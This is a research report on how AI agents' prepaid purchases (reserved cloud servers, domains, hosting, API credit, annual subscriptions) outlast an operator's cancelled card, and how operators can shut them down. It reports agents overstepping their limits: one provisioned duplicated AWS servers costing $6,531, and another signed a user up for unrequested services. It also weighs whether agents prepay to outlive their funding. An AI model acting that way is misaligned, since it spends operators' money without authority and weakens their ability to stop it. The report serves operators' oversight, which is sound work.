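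The counts don't show why Gemini 2.0 Flash spent so much. It may have treated the best version as the user's likely preference, or it may have given little weight to spending someone else's money. In the same paper, agents advising on whether to keep a newspaper subscription recommended keeping it in 27 of 30 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cited advertisements offering discounts. This suggests that an agent may not let unneeded services lapse as its operator expects, but the evidence comes from one website and three old models, and keeping the subscription may have been reasonable advice.

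Prepaying also means giving up money now to save money later. *EconEvals* (2025) tests how models make this kind of choice for a user. The model chooses between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The later sum rises in small steps (from $101 to $120 for the one-year delay). If a model's answers are consistent enough, the point at which it switches to the later sum gives the annual interest rate implied by its choices. Other questions state the user's interest rate in the instructions to test whether the model can apply it correctly.

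Compared with paying $100 a month, an agent that buys the $960 annual plan pays $860 more at the start and saves $100 in each of the next eleven months. That is a return of about 4.3% a month, or 67% a year, far above the 20% maximum that *EconEvals* offers for waiting a year. A model that would wait a year for $120 should therefore strongly prefer the annual plan if its funding is safe. A modest risk of losing that funding would cancel the advantage, but the money in the *EconEvals* questions is certain to arrive. An experimenter could adapt the questions by adding a chance that the user loses the money.

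None of these experiments varies the length of a contract. No published test appears to give an agent a choice between monthly and annual plans for the same service. Nobody can therefore say how often agents prepay, or whether they prepay more when they expect to lose their funding.

### Managing money over a longer period

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) is closer to the subject because its buyers need AI services. In one scenario, a language model plays the founder of a startup with $200,000 to spend and a negotiated contract with a provider. In each round the founder needs at least one fine-tuning service (further training of a model), one hosting service and one inference service (running the model). In the instructions, these are worth $12,000, $6,000 and $3,000 respectively. Once the contract begins, the model's only decision is how much to pay each week.

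A buyer like this keeps some influence over the provider because it can stop paying if the service is poor. It gives up that influence if it pays for many weeks at once. The scenario would test prepayment if the provider offered a discount for paying early and the founder learned that its investors might withdraw the rest of the budget.

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether a model can stay coherent while running a simulated vending machine business over a long period, where each subtask is very simple. The models of early 2025 often did worse as the run went on. An agent with this weakness could accidentally keep paying for services, since it may have to remember a renewal date eleven months after the purchase.

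*AutoVend* (2026) surveys the many larger simulations researchers had built by then. Vending-Bench 2 extends the original to a simulated year. Merchant-Bench and StoreBench each give the agent an online store, RetailBench gives it a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench gives it up to four online stores that share a warehouse. In all of these, the agent is a seller whose decisions affect its stock and cash long afterwards. A long server contract would have a similar effect.

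These simulations score an agent mainly on how much its business has made. *AutoVend* points out that a final result reveals little about why an agent did well or badly. An agent that bought a $960 annual plan and never used it would finish with $960 less, and the total wouldn't show why. Business Arena, a simulation of a single cross-border shop, would be more useful here because its designers trace gains and losses to particular actions.

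The end date is another problem. If a simulation stops after a year and counts only money, an agent gains nothing from service after that, so it has good reason to avoid long terms late in the run. An agent with a real budget usually has no such date. As *AutoVend* describes them, none of these simulations is about an owner who can take the money back.

### The $6,531 scan

On 9 May 2026 an agent called JertLinc3522 asked to join DN42, a hobby network where people practise the techniques that connect the internet's main networks. Its operator wanted an index of the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), a first-hand account from the hobbyists' side, reproduces the request. The agent wrote that its operator had set a deadline for the following week because its AWS key would expire then.

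According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account. The agent decided it needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services, to scan a network at 20 gigabits per second. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, creating duplicates of the whole system. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

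This was a running bill, caused mainly by error. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job, and at that price the operator could have rented one for almost 109 years with $6,531.30.

Other people may also have caused some of the bill. Lan Tian's post has sections on wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic and on trying to catch it in "tarpits", traps that keep an automated visitor busy. The bill is therefore an unreliable measure of what the agent would have spent without interference.

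This is the one reported case in which an agent knew when it would lose access to its resources, because its key had an expiry date. There is no sign that it tried to secure anything beyond that date, but it had little reason to. It expected to finish its task within the week, and the key's expiry would not have shut down the servers. It did buy far more capacity than it needed at the time, and the deadline may have encouraged this, since a faster scan needs larger servers. But one episode isn't enough to tell whether the cause was haste or poor judgement.

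InfoQ attributes the late discovery to AWS's billing data, which can be up to 24 hours behind, while the account activity log shows a new server within minutes. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, recommends setting alerts based on that log and blocking expensive server types. Both would have helped here. However, an agent that bought a small server on a three-year plan would get past the block and might never cause the kind of bill that alerted this operator.

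The same article describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day. That was also a running bill, but no agent had bought anything. Attackers had stolen access keys from one of the agency's servers and used them to run Claude models.

### Purchases that nobody requested

Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an AI agent to fix a problem on his computer. Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, reports that the agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he had not requested. Posta was unsure what else it had touched.

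Smith's article does not name the services or give their price or contract length, so the harm could have been a recurring bill, a lasting service or only an unused account. The agent most likely thought it needed the services for the repair, and nothing suggests that it wanted them for itself. Solo.io also uses the story commercially, to explain why it built a tool for monitoring agents on employees' laptops.

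The case shows that an agent can become a buyer without its operator intending it. The operator of the DN42 agent had handed over a cloud account for the job, but Posta had asked for a repair, so he had no reason to set a spending limit or look for a new subscription. Similarly, the husband of the company's chief executive, Idit Levine, asked Claude to fix his computer and found out days later that it had changed other settings too. An unnoticed subscription, unlike a changed setting, may renew and bring another charge. Few companies are well placed to catch this. In a survey of 235 security leaders at large enterprises that Smith cites, 86% said they did not enforce access policies for AI identities.

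The clearest example of a lasting purchase that went wrong is still the domain bought, apparently by mistake, in Cloudflare and Stripe's demonstration video. There appear to be no public reports of an agent buying an unwanted annual plan or a large amount of credit, or prepaying to outlast its budget.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that such purchases are rare. A running bill grows until somebody notices it, and a charge as large as $6,531.30 is likely to be reported. A mistaken annual plan produces one ordinary charge, perhaps $120, and then nothing for a year. An operator would be most likely to discover it at renewal, but Cloudflare and Stripe launched their scheme in 2026, so few if any of the annual plans that agents have bought through it have come up for renewal.

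## Contract terms: reserved and prepaid cloud compute

A three-year reservation at one of the largest cloud providers is usually not the purchase most likely to outlast an agent's budget. It mostly lowers the price of servers that the account rents, while disks, network traffic and other items are still billed monthly. If the card stops working, that bill goes unpaid, and the provider eventually suspends the whole account, including the server with the prepaid discount. A small server paid for by the year at a minor hosting company can cost a tenth as much and run for longer.

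### What the large clouds sell

The table shows the main long-term offers for rented servers, according to the published terms of AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud. A Capacity Block is a reservation of servers with GPUs, the chips that run most AI models.

| Product | Longest term | Payment | Who on the customer's side can end the contract early |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Reserved Instance | 3 years | All, part or nothing upfront | Nobody, but the account owner can resell some types |
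| AWS Savings Plan | 3 years | All, part or nothing upfront | The buyer, within seven days and the same calendar month |
| AWS Capacity Block | 182 days | All upfront | Nobody |
| Azure reservation | 3 years | Upfront or monthly | The reservation's owner, for a partial refund |
| Google committed-use discount | Just under 6 years | Monthly | Nobody, though support may help with a mistaken purchase |

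An AWS Reserved Instance lowers the price of one type of server. AWS now recommends Savings Plans instead, which cover a wider range of usage. According to AWS's *Savings Plans FAQs*, the buyer commits to spending a fixed amount per hour for one or three years and gets a discount of up to 72%. Google sells both kinds of commitment, for set amounts of processing and memory or for hourly spending. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, sells reservations for particular resources. According to Microsoft's *Azure reservations*, these cost the same in total whether the customer pays upfront or monthly, so an agent that prepays gets no extra discount.

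Buying a Reserved Instance, a Savings Plan or an Azure reservation does not start a server, and running servers don't stop when it expires. The same is true of AWS's similarly named Capacity Reservation, which holds space for a server at the normal price. AWS's *Concepts for Amazon EC2 Capacity Reservations* states that servers "continue to run uninterrupted" after such a reservation ends. In all these cases, anyone with permission to delete servers in the account can stop the server at any time, however long the contract has left.

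Capacity Blocks are closer to buying the machines themselves. The buyer reserves up to 64 servers, starting up to eight weeks ahead, and pays the full price upfront. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* lists permitted lengths of one to 14 days, or whole weeks up to 182 days. Half an hour before the end, AWS begins shutting down whatever is still running to free the machines for the next customer. No other product in the table involves a shutdown when the term ends. The operator can shut the servers down sooner but gets no money back.

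During the block, AWS charges for the use of the servers only if they run a paid operating system. Disks cost extra, but the bill for them may not come until the block is over. If an agent buys a 14-day block that starts on 2 September, the block ends in the middle of the month. AWS sends the September bill in early October, so cancelling the card on 5 September would not affect the servers.

Cancelling the card within minutes of ordering a Capacity Block might stop the purchase. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, AWS bills the account between five minutes and 12 hours after the order and releases the block if the payment fails. Cancelling the card should also prevent an extension, since AWS charges for the added days.

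### Getting out of the contract

According to AWS's *Returning a purchased Savings Plan*, a buyer can return a plan of $100 an hour or less within seven days and get a full refund of any upfront payment. The window also closes at the end of the calendar month, so a buyer who signs at 8 p.m. UTC on 30 September has four hours. A three-year plan at the $100 limit comes to about $2.6 million. Only the account's root user (its original login) or a user with the specific permission can return a plan. The edition of AWS's *Quotas and restrictions* for its Chinese regions sets a maximum of ten returns a year.

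A Reserved Instance has no return window. The buyer can cancel an order queued for a later date but not a completed purchase, according to AWS's *Buy Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2*. AWS refunds part of the upfront fee if it ends the programme, or if the customer chooses to leave after AWS raises the price because of higher Windows or Red Hat licence fees.

Otherwise, the operator has to find a buyer. AWS's *Sell Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 in the Reserved Instance Marketplace* sets conditions that rule out many agents' accounts. The reservation must be a Standard one that has been active for at least 30 days and has at least a month left. The seller needs a bank account with a US address, and AWS can take two weeks to verify a new one. Only the root user can register the account as a seller. AWS keeps 12% of the upfront price the buyer pays, and each account can sell up to $50,000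 of reservations over its lifetime.

Azure has more lenient terms. Microsoft refunds the unused days of most server reservations and currently charges no fee, though it may introduce one of 12%. A customer can cancel up to $50,000 of commitments in any 12-month period, which is far more than a typical agent's budget. This limit can delay the cancellation of a larger commitment. In Microsoft's example, a customer with a three-year reservation at $3,000 a month cannot cancel until they have paid $58,000. Only an owner or administrator of the reservation can request a refund, which goes to the card used for the purchase. A customer can also exchange a reservation for another worth at least as much as what remains, but the new reservation starts a full term.

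Google Cloud offers the least help, because it does not let customers cancel a spending commitment and tells anyone who bought one by accident to contact billing support. Customers who commit to particular hardware can turn on automatic renewal or extend a three-year term to just under six years. Either choice adds to what the operator will owe, so both settings are worth checking. An agent that has just opened its own account probably couldn't make such a commitment, since Google excludes projects with no payment history.

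### A dead card and a three-year reservation

Suppose an agent opens an AWS account and pays $1,095 on 10 August 2026 for a three-year, All Upfront reservation, or $1 a day. The agent starts a matching Linux server, whose disk, backups and traffic cost another $5 a month. On 20 August the operator cancels the card, the only payment method on the account.

The next table shows what happens to the account from that point. The suspension date is an assumption, because AWS doesn't publish how long after a failed payment it suspends an account.

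| Date | Event | Interval that AWS publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Early September 2026 | The charge for August fails | Monthly billing |
| 1 October 2026 (assumed) | AWS suspends the account | None |
| 31 October 2026 | AWS closes the account | 30 days after suspension |
| 30 December 2026 or 29 January 2027 | The closure becomes permanent and AWS deletes the content | 60 or 90 days after closure |
| 9 August 2029 | The reservation would have ended | 1,095 days after purchase |

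AWS's customer agreement allows it to suspend an account for non-payment as soon as it gives notice, and to bill more often than monthly if it doubts the customer will pay. Kraig E., answering a question on AWS's public forum, wrote that AWS can suspend an account at any time of the month once a bill is unpaid, but he could not confirm how many warnings it sends.

The deletion date is also uncertain because two AWS pages give figures that don't match. The 60-day figure comes from AWS's help page on suspended accounts, updated in March 2026, and the 90-day figure from its guide to closing an account. The two would agree if the 90 days ran from suspension, but in the guide they run from closure. AWS could also delete the content before either date, because in the customer agreement it doesn't promise to keep the content of an account it terminates for non-payment.

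AWS does not publish when a suspended account's servers stop running. In a forum answer, *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, David C says that customers lose access to their running servers on suspension, but AWS does not terminate the servers immediately. A program might therefore keep running for a while on a machine that nobody can log in to. David C does not mention whether the program could still reach the internet.

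When the operator cancelled the card, the reservation had 1,085 days left. The server will run for only 42 of them if it stops at suspension, or 72 if it lasts until closure, so unpaid charges of a few dollars have cut the remaining term by more than 90%. At closure, $1,013 of the $1,095 is still unused, and AWS does not refund it to a customer who has failed to pay. The University of Iowa similarly warns its AWS account holders that they lose any unused reservation when an account closes.

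Suspension can also stop the operator from deleting resources. In a suspended AWS account, the customer cannot delete them and AWS's support staff cannot do it for the customer. The operator must either wait for the account to close or pay the overdue bill, and AWS reactivates services within a few minutes of a card payment. If the agent runs on a server in that account, paying a $5 bill to regain access could restart the agent before the operator can delete the server. It is safer to delete the server before the account is suspended.

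An Azure subscription with an overdue payment stays active at first. Once Microsoft disables it, the customer can delete resources but can't create or change them, according to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*. Microsoft permanently deletes the subscription after one to 90 days, depending on its type.

At Google, an overdue balance may at first only slow some services down or block new projects. An operator who controls the billing account can act sooner by disabling billing on a project, which, according to Google Cloud, shuts down every billable service in it and may leave some data unrecoverable. The shutdown may not be immediate, since Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* warns of a lag between suspending a billing account and terminating what it paid for. Deleting the whole project instead may not be possible, because Google Cloud places a lien on any project that buys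 a hardware commitment, and a lien normally blocks deletion.

### When credit pays the monthly bill

The AWS timeline applies only if a charge fails. If the default card does not work, AWS can charge any other valid payment method on the account. If the account belongs to a company's AWS organisation, the company normally pays the bill, so the agent's card may not matter.

Credit has the same effect. AWS lets customers pay for future usage through Advance Pay, and it also gives out promotional credit under separate terms. If the account in the example held $180 in credit that AWS could apply to every charge, the credit would cover $5 a month for three years, and AWS would have no reason to suspend the account for non-payment. The remaining term would rise from about six weeks to 1,085 days. After that, the server would return to the full hourly price, and the first unpaid bill would start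 the same sequence.

An operator who wants to know how long a reserved server will last needs to check the credit balance, the other payment methods and the monthly bill. For example, $180 in credit would cover a $60 monthly bill for three months. The cheap rate lasts until the reservation's end date at most.

### A server paid by the year

A virtual server is a share of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer. Many smaller hosts sell virtual servers at a single price that covers the processor, memory, disk and a traffic allowance. Suppose the agent had paid $120 on 10 August for a year of this service. When the operator cancels the card ten days later, the next payment is 355 days away. The host sends no bill before then, so the server runs for more than eight times as long as the AWS server whose discount cost $1,095.

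This holds only if the price covers everything. A host that charges extra for traffic above the allowance could send a bill after a busy month and might suspend service if the bill goes unpaid.

A failed renewal may not stop the server on the same day. DigitalOcean's *Late Payments* describes in general terms how the cloud host handles overdue accounts. The company first blocks new purchases but leaves existing servers running, then powers them down if the account stays overdue, and may later delete them. Wasabi, a storage company, publishes a day-by-day schedule in *Pay-Go Delinquency Timing*. An unpaid account works fully until day 30 and then loses the ability to upload. It loses all access on day 61 and faces deletion on day 90. An operator can calculate the remaining term from Wasabi's schedule but has to guess when AWS will suspend an account.

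Anyone with the login can stop a server early even if it is paid for by the year, and so can the host. Whether the host refunds any of the $120 depends on its refund policy and the law.

### Stopping the machine and stopping the debt

Closing an AWS account cuts off its services, though this can take several hours to reach every region. AWS still bills the customer for Reserved Instances and Savings Plans until they expire. Subscriptions to other companies' software through the AWS Marketplace also continue until the customer cancels them.

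For example, an agent commits to a three-year Savings Plan at $0.10 an hour with nothing upfront, which is about $73 a month and $2,628 in total. If the operator closes the account after two months, it still owes $2,482, and AWS may charge 1.5% monthly interest on late payments. In AWS re:Post's *Impact of Spend Plan commitments on Account Closeout*, a customer asks whether they can pay off such a plan when closing an account, because the card on file might later stop working. The only reply is that they probably can't.

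The reverse mistake is to end the contract but leave the server running. If the operator returns a Savings Plan, sells a Reserved Instance or gets a refund from Azure, any server that used the discount keeps running at full price. An operator who takes the refund email as proof that the server was shut down may end up with a higher monthly bill.

Deleting a server may not stop the charges. According to AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges*, some AWS services treat a deleted server as a failure and start a replacement. Elastic Beanstalk, which manages the servers behind web applications, does this, so the operator has to shut down the Beanstalk environment first. AWS also keeps charging for some disks, backups and reserved network addresses after their server is deleted. Turning off an AWS region doesn't stop charges for anything left there, and the operator can no longer reach it.

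To recover as much money as possible from AWS, an operator should put its own card on the account, delete the servers, return or sell what it can, and then close the account. In the $1,095 example, the reservation cannot go on sale until 9 September, after the first charge has failed. AWS accepts only sellers in good standing, so the operator would probably have to pay the overdue bill before listing the reservation. If the operator is worried about what the agent might do in the meantime, it should delete the server immediately, since it can still sell the reservation afterwards.

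## Contract terms: domains, hosting, API credit and annual subscriptions

A buyer can pay for a domain name up to ten years ahead, longer than any commitment the large clouds sell. At about $10 a year, ten years of registration costs less than one year of the $120 hosting plan. A small budget also easily covers hosting, software subscriptions and credit with model providers, and most of these have no separate monthly bill like the one that can cut short a reserved server at AWS.

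### Buying a name and giving it back

A registrar sells domain names, and a registry keeps the central list of names under one ending, such as .com. ICANN sets the rules for generic endings like .com and .org. According to ICANN's *FAQs*, registrars can sell these names in one-year steps, as long as the unexpired term never exceeds ten years. An agent could buy ten years at once, or stay near the limit by adding a year every year. Country endings such as .uk have their own rules.

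A customer who cancels the card just after registering a domain still owes the fee. ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, the standard contract for registrars, lets them accept a card only if the customer's obligation to pay becomes "final and non-revocable" once the registration is active.

The registrar can reverse the sale cheaply for a short time after registration. ICANN's *AGP Limits Policy and Draft Implementation Plan* describes an "add grace period", typically the first five days, when a registrar can delete a name and get a credit from the registry. But NIC.UA, a registrar, warns that some registries offer no such period, and that whether the customer gets a refund depends on the registrar's policy.

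Registries limit credits for names deleted within five days of registration because some buyers used that period to try out names for free, a practice that ICANN's *Q27 Life Cycle Diagram* calls domain tasting. Under Nominet's *UK Add Grace Period Limits Policy* (2026), which takes effect for .uk names in February 2027, a registrar can get refunds each month for up to 50 deleted names or 10% of its net new registrations, whichever is greater. A registrar with 2,000 net new names in a month could therefore get refunds for 200. One mistaken purchase by an agent would rarely push a registrar over its limit, so an operator who notices within five days should ask the registrar for a refund.

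After the grace period, a customer can still end the registration, but the registrar no longer gets a credit to pass on. The 2013 agreement requires the registrar to delete the name within 45 days of either the registrar or the customer terminating their contract, with exceptions such as litigation or bankruptcy.

If a domain name is deleted, a stranger can later register it and receive email meant for the old address. An operator with the login can instead change the domain's settings so that it no longer points anywhere. Neither step stops the server, which remains reachable at its IP address.

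### When a registration expires

Suppose the agent registers a .com name for one year on 10 August 2026 and the operator cancels the card soon afterwards. The table gives the latest date each step could happen, based on the notice and suspension rules in ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* and the maximum periods listed by AEserver, a registrar.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
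| About 10 July and 3 August | The registrar sends two reminders |
| 10 August | The registration expires |
| 15 August | The registrar has sent a third notice |
| 16 September | The name stops working |
| 24 September | The registrar deletes the registration |
| 24 October | The former holder can no longer restore it |
| 29 October | Anyone can register the name |

A domain name could keep working for up to 37 days after the paid term ends, because the registrar only has to interrupt it for the last eight days in which the holder can still renew, though it may do so earlier. ICANN also lets registrars delete a name at any time after expiry, and a name deleted within eight days must stop working on the expiry date.

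During the 30 days after a domain name is deleted, it does not work, but the registrar must restore it if the former holder asks. There may be a fee, according to ICANN's *Part V*, a guide to renewal. A name deleted in the first five days after purchase normally skips this 30-day period, so an early deletion is harder to undo.

Renewal reminders go to the registrant's contact address, so the operator will not see them if that address is the agent's mailbox. An operator who wants the name to lapse can ignore them, provided the account has no second card, prepaid balance or other way to pay for renewal. A billing dispute over the renewal could delay the end of the registration, since it is one of the circumstances in which the registrar agreement allows a registrar to keep an expired name.

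### When a registrar will step in

A registrar can switch off a domain name at any time during its term by setting its status to clientHold, which removes it from the internet's address system. Since April 2024, registrars have had to act when they have good evidence that someone is using a generic domain for "DNS abuse". ICANN's *Advisory* limits the term to malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (redirecting users to fraudulent sites) and spam that delivers any of these.

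In the Advisory's first example, a five-day-old domain leads only to a fake bank login page, and the registrar suspends it within two business days of the report. In the second, the fake page is on part of a car dealership's three-year-old site. The registrar asks the owner to remove the page instead of suspending the domain, because suspension would also cut off the company's email and its franchisees' sites.

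An agent's ordinary website would not qualify for suspension under these rules just because its operator wanted it gone. The operator might have more success if the agent gave false contact details. Anyone can report an inaccuracy, and the registrar then has to take reasonable steps to investigate. The registrar has grounds to suspend or cancel the registration if the registrant knowingly gave false details, or fails for more than 15 days to answer the registrar's questions about its contact details.

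Some new domains are suspended without anyone having complained about them. When a customer registers a first domain with AWS, AWS emails a confirmation link that works for between three and 15 days. AWS's *My domain is suspended (status is ClientHold)* lists failure to click the link as one reason for suspension, along with a failed renewal payment and a breach of the acceptable use policy. But an agent that can read its own email could click the link.

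### A ten-year domain in a closed AWS account

A domain registered through Route 53, the AWS service that sells and manages domains, depends on the AWS account, even if the buyer has paid for it years ahead. The edition of *My Amazon account is closed or permanently closed* for AWS's Chinese regions says that AWS suspends the domain within five days of the account's closure and deletes it 30 days later. The European edition of AWS's *Best practices for Amazon Route 53 domain registration* gives the same intervals and also applies them to suspended accounts.

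In the earlier $1,095 example, the operator cancels the card on 20 August 2026 and AWS suspends the account on 1 October (an assumed date). If the agent had also registered a domain through AWS on 10 August for ten years, until August 2036, the domain would stop working by about 6 October, 47 days after the card was cancelled, and AWS would delete it around 5 November.

The customer can reopen a closed AWS account for 90 days, but the domain may be gone before that period ends, so an operator who wants to keep the name has only about five weeks. Names that AWS registers through another company, Gandi, are an exception. AWS hands these over to Gandi when the account closes permanently, so an operator who wants one deleted may have to deal with Gandi.

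AWS's *How do I troubleshoot domain transfer failures in Route 53?* still describes an older arrangement, in which AWS keeps a closed account's domains until they expire. The Route 53 documentation is more specific, but an operator who needs a domain to stop working should check that it has stopped.

AWS also warns about using a domain in Route 53 for the email address of the same account's root user. When AWS suspends the domain, email to that address stops, so the operator can't receive the password reset needed to get back into the account. An operator who finds that an agent has set up an account this way should change the address before closing anything.

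If the agent buys the domain from a separate registrar, closing the AWS account does not affect the registration. The domain would point to a server that no longer exists, but the agent could point it to another one.

### Hosting, paid and free

Shared hosting puts many customers' websites on one server, and companies commonly sell it for terms of one to four years. The longest terms usually have the lowest monthly price.

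Many hosts offer a refund in the first month or so. After that, a customer who deletes a site takes it offline immediately but usually gets no money back. The host can also take a site down for breaking its rules.

Hosting plans often include a free domain for the first year. If an agent buys four years of hosting with a one-year domain and the operator cancels the card, the site loses its domain after about a year, but its files stay on the server for another three. Hostinger, which sells both, sends five renewal emails before a domain expires. An operator who sees one may discover the hosting plan.

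Static hosting serves fixed files, such as web pages and images, without running a program for each visitor. It is cheap enough that several companies, including GitHub, offer it free. An agent that publishes a page on a free host pays nothing, so the page has no end date and no charge appears on a card statement. The page has no unexpired prepaid value, but it may outlast everything else the agent set up. It stays online until someone deletes it or closes the account, or the provider withdraws the service.

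A free static site cannot host a running agent, so it matters less for shutdown than a server does. But it could keep an outdated price list or a false statement online under the operator's name.

### How long $500 of API credit lasts

A balance of $500 in API credit lasts ten days if the agent spends $50 a day and 500 days if it spends $1 a day. If the credit expires in *e* days, the remaining term in days is

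min(*B* / *r*, *e*),

where *B* is the balance and *r* is the amount the agent spends each day. With a one-year expiry, the agent spending $1 a day loses its last $135 and stops after 365 days. Expiry makes a difference only if the agent spends less than about $1.37 a day.

Past spending is a poor guide to *r* after the budget is withdrawn. An agent that notices the change, or has less work, might cut its spending from $50 a day to $5, and its credit would then last 100 days instead of ten. Switching to a cheaper model would also make the credit last longer. An operator who needs a definite last date should use the credit's expiry date.

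OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* and Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* both state that prepaid credit expires after one year and that the expiry date can't be extended. OpenRouter, which resells many companies' models through one account, reserves the right to cancel unused credit after a year but does not say that it always will. The three companies differ more in how a customer can get out of the purchase.

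| | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry of purchased credit | One year, or 180 days if bought in Japan after 13 November 2026 | One year | Possible after one year |
| Refund of unused credit | Only in exceptional cases, such as a billing error | None | On request within 24 hours, less the fee |
| Leaving | Cancelling the billing plan leaves the credit usable | Closing the account ends the credit | Deleting the account ends the credit |
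| Automatic top-up | On by default when setting up billing | Off until the customer sets it up | Off until the customer sets it up |

OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee on card purchases, so an operator who gets a refund of $500 in credit would still lose $27.50. It never refunds cryptocurrency payments. An operator who reviews the agent's card spending every morning would usually be in time to claim a refund, but one who waits for the monthly statement would be too late.

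Cancelling the billing plan on a prepaid OpenAI account only turns off automatic top-up, so an agent can carry on until the balance runs out. An operator with access to the account should revoke the agent's API keys, which stops calls made with them whatever the balance. OpenAI can also suspend or terminate a customer's credit under its *Service credit terms*. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), credit expires when the account is closed. Both companies prohibit transfers, so the operator cannot keep the credit by moving it to another account.

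Reversing the payment can also end the service. If a customer disputes a payment or gets a refund, OpenAI removes the same amount of credit. Reversing the payment for a year of hosting does not automatically end the hosting.

Even an empty balance may not stop an agent straight away. OpenAI warns that calls can continue for a short time after the credit runs out, and it deducts the overspend from the next purchase. The *Supplemental Paid Credit Terms* for Google's AI Studio let the company either suspend a customer whose credit has run out or charge for further use. OpenRouter offers free models with low daily limits, so an agent there might still make a few calls.

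Some credit lasts longer than a year. The AI provider Runware promises in *Do credits or funds expire?* that purchased credit never expires, so $500 would last the full 500 days at $1 a day. Anthropic sells usage credits to subscribers of its Claude apps, separately from its API credit. Usage credits bought before 7 December 2026 have no expiry date, while those bought later generally expire after 12 months.

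### Automatic top-up

Automatic top-up buys more credit whenever the balance falls to a set level. Suppose an agent spends $50 a day and its account refills to $500 each time the balance reaches $50. When the operator cancels the card, the balance could be anywhere from $50 to $500, which would last one to ten days, or five and a half on average. Refilling to $100 instead would reduce the maximum to two days.

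OpenAI lets customers set a monthly limit on automatic purchases, but manual purchases do not count towards it. An agent with permission to manage billing could therefore exceed the limit by buying credit manually. The maximum balance OpenAI allows, which depends on the account's usage and payment history, is a firmer cap on how much credit can build up.

Cancelling the card makes the next automatic top-up fail. At Black Forest Labs, which sells image models, the feature can switch itself off after a failed charge, according to the help page *How do I set up auto top-up?*. Other providers may leave it on. Anthropic's terms authorise the company to keep charging for top-ups until the customer opts out. If an operator later adds a working card, perhaps to regain access to the account, without first turning off automatic top-up, the new card could pay for more of the usage the operator was trying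 to stop.

### Subscriptions that run for a year

Software companies sell annual plans either prepaid or as commitments billed monthly. Suppose a design program costs $240 for a year in advance, or $22 a month with a twelve-month commitment. If the operator cancels the card after three months, the agent has nine more months of access on the prepaid plan. On the monthly plan, payments totaling $198 remain, and the contract determines how much of that the vendor can claim.

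Vendors rarely cut off a customer on the day a card fails, since many cards fail because they have expired or are temporarily short of funds. They usually email the account's contact and retry the card over several days or weeks, often leaving the service on. If every attempt fails, they may cancel the subscription, restrict it or move the account to a free plan. They handle a failed renewal payment on a prepaid plan the same way, so a one-year subscription can last somewhat longer than a year.

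Whether a subscription renews also depends on how the operator withdraws the card. If the bank closes the card without replacing it, the renewal should fail. If the bank issues a new number, the card network may pass it to vendors that stored the old one, and the subscription could renew as usual. An operator who reports a card lost to stop an agent's spending should ask the bank to block these updates.

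Cancelling a subscription usually only stops its renewal, so the agent keeps its access until the paid term ends. To cut off access sooner, the operator has to remove the agent's user account or revoke its keys within the product.

Some subscriptions also supply other services. Anthropic's Max, Ultra and Team plans include monthly API credit that expires at the end of the billing cycle if unused. If an agent had prepaid a year of such a plan and linked it to an API account, it could receive new credit every month after the operator cancelled the card. The API balance would look too small to last to the operator, but it would keep refilling without another charge.

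### How the services compare

The table assumes that the operator has cancelled the card, that no other payment method is available and that nobody has taken any other step. The AWS rows use the suspension date assumed in the earlier example.

| Service | Typical remaining term | What ends it sooner | Who can do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved server at AWS | Six to ten weeks if other charges go unpaid, or up to three years if credit covers them | Deleting the server or suspending the account | Anyone with permission to delete it; AWS |
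| AWS Capacity Block | Until the block ends, after at most 182 days of use | Shutting down the servers | Anyone with permission to do so; AWS |
| Virtual server paid by the year | Up to a year, plus any grace period | Deleting the server | Anyone with the login; the host |
| Domain at a separate registrar | Up to ten years, plus as much as 37 days | Changing its settings, deletion or suspension | Anyone with the login; the registrar; the registry |
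| Domain in Route 53 | About seven weeks if other AWS charges go unpaid, otherwise the paid term | Closing the account, deletion or suspension | The AWS account's owner; AWS |
| Shared hosting | Up to four years on common plans | Deleting the site | Anyone with the login; the host |
| Free static hosting | No fixed end | Deleting the site or closing the account | Anyone with the login; the host |
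| API credit | Balance divided by daily use, usually up to a year | Revoking the keys, closing the account or, at OpenAI, reversing the payment | The account's administrators; the provider; the cardholder, through a dispute |
| Annual subscription, prepaid | The rest of the year, plus any grace period | Removing the agent's access | The account's administrators; the vendor |
| Annual subscription, billed monthly | Until the next charge fails, plus some days or weeks | Removing the agent's access | The account's administrators; the vendor |

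## Law and contract: can the purchase be undone?

Suppose an operator tells an agent to "get hosting" for a new website, expecting to pay $15 a month. The agent pays $216 for a two-year plan. When the operator notices three days later, the host has delivered about 89 cents' worth of service. The operator may want the other $215 back, the site offline, or both, and may well get one without the other.

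| What happens | Money | Service |
|---|---|---|
| The operator turns off automatic renewal | Lost | Runs for the full two years |
| The operator deletes the site, and the host refuses a refund | Lost | Ends immediately |
| The host refunds the payment but leaves the server on | Returned | Continues until somebody shuts it down |
| The host refunds the payment and closes the account | Returned | Ends |

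Anyone with the login can delete the site, but a refund requires the host's cooperation or a successful card dispute, and the login may still work afterward.

The simplest way to recover the money is through the host's refund policy, which often covers the first month. The law matters more when the policy doesn't cover the purchase or the host refuses a refund. Nobody is likely to go to court over $216, but the law still influences what the host and the card issuer will agree to.

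### The Stripe Projects terms

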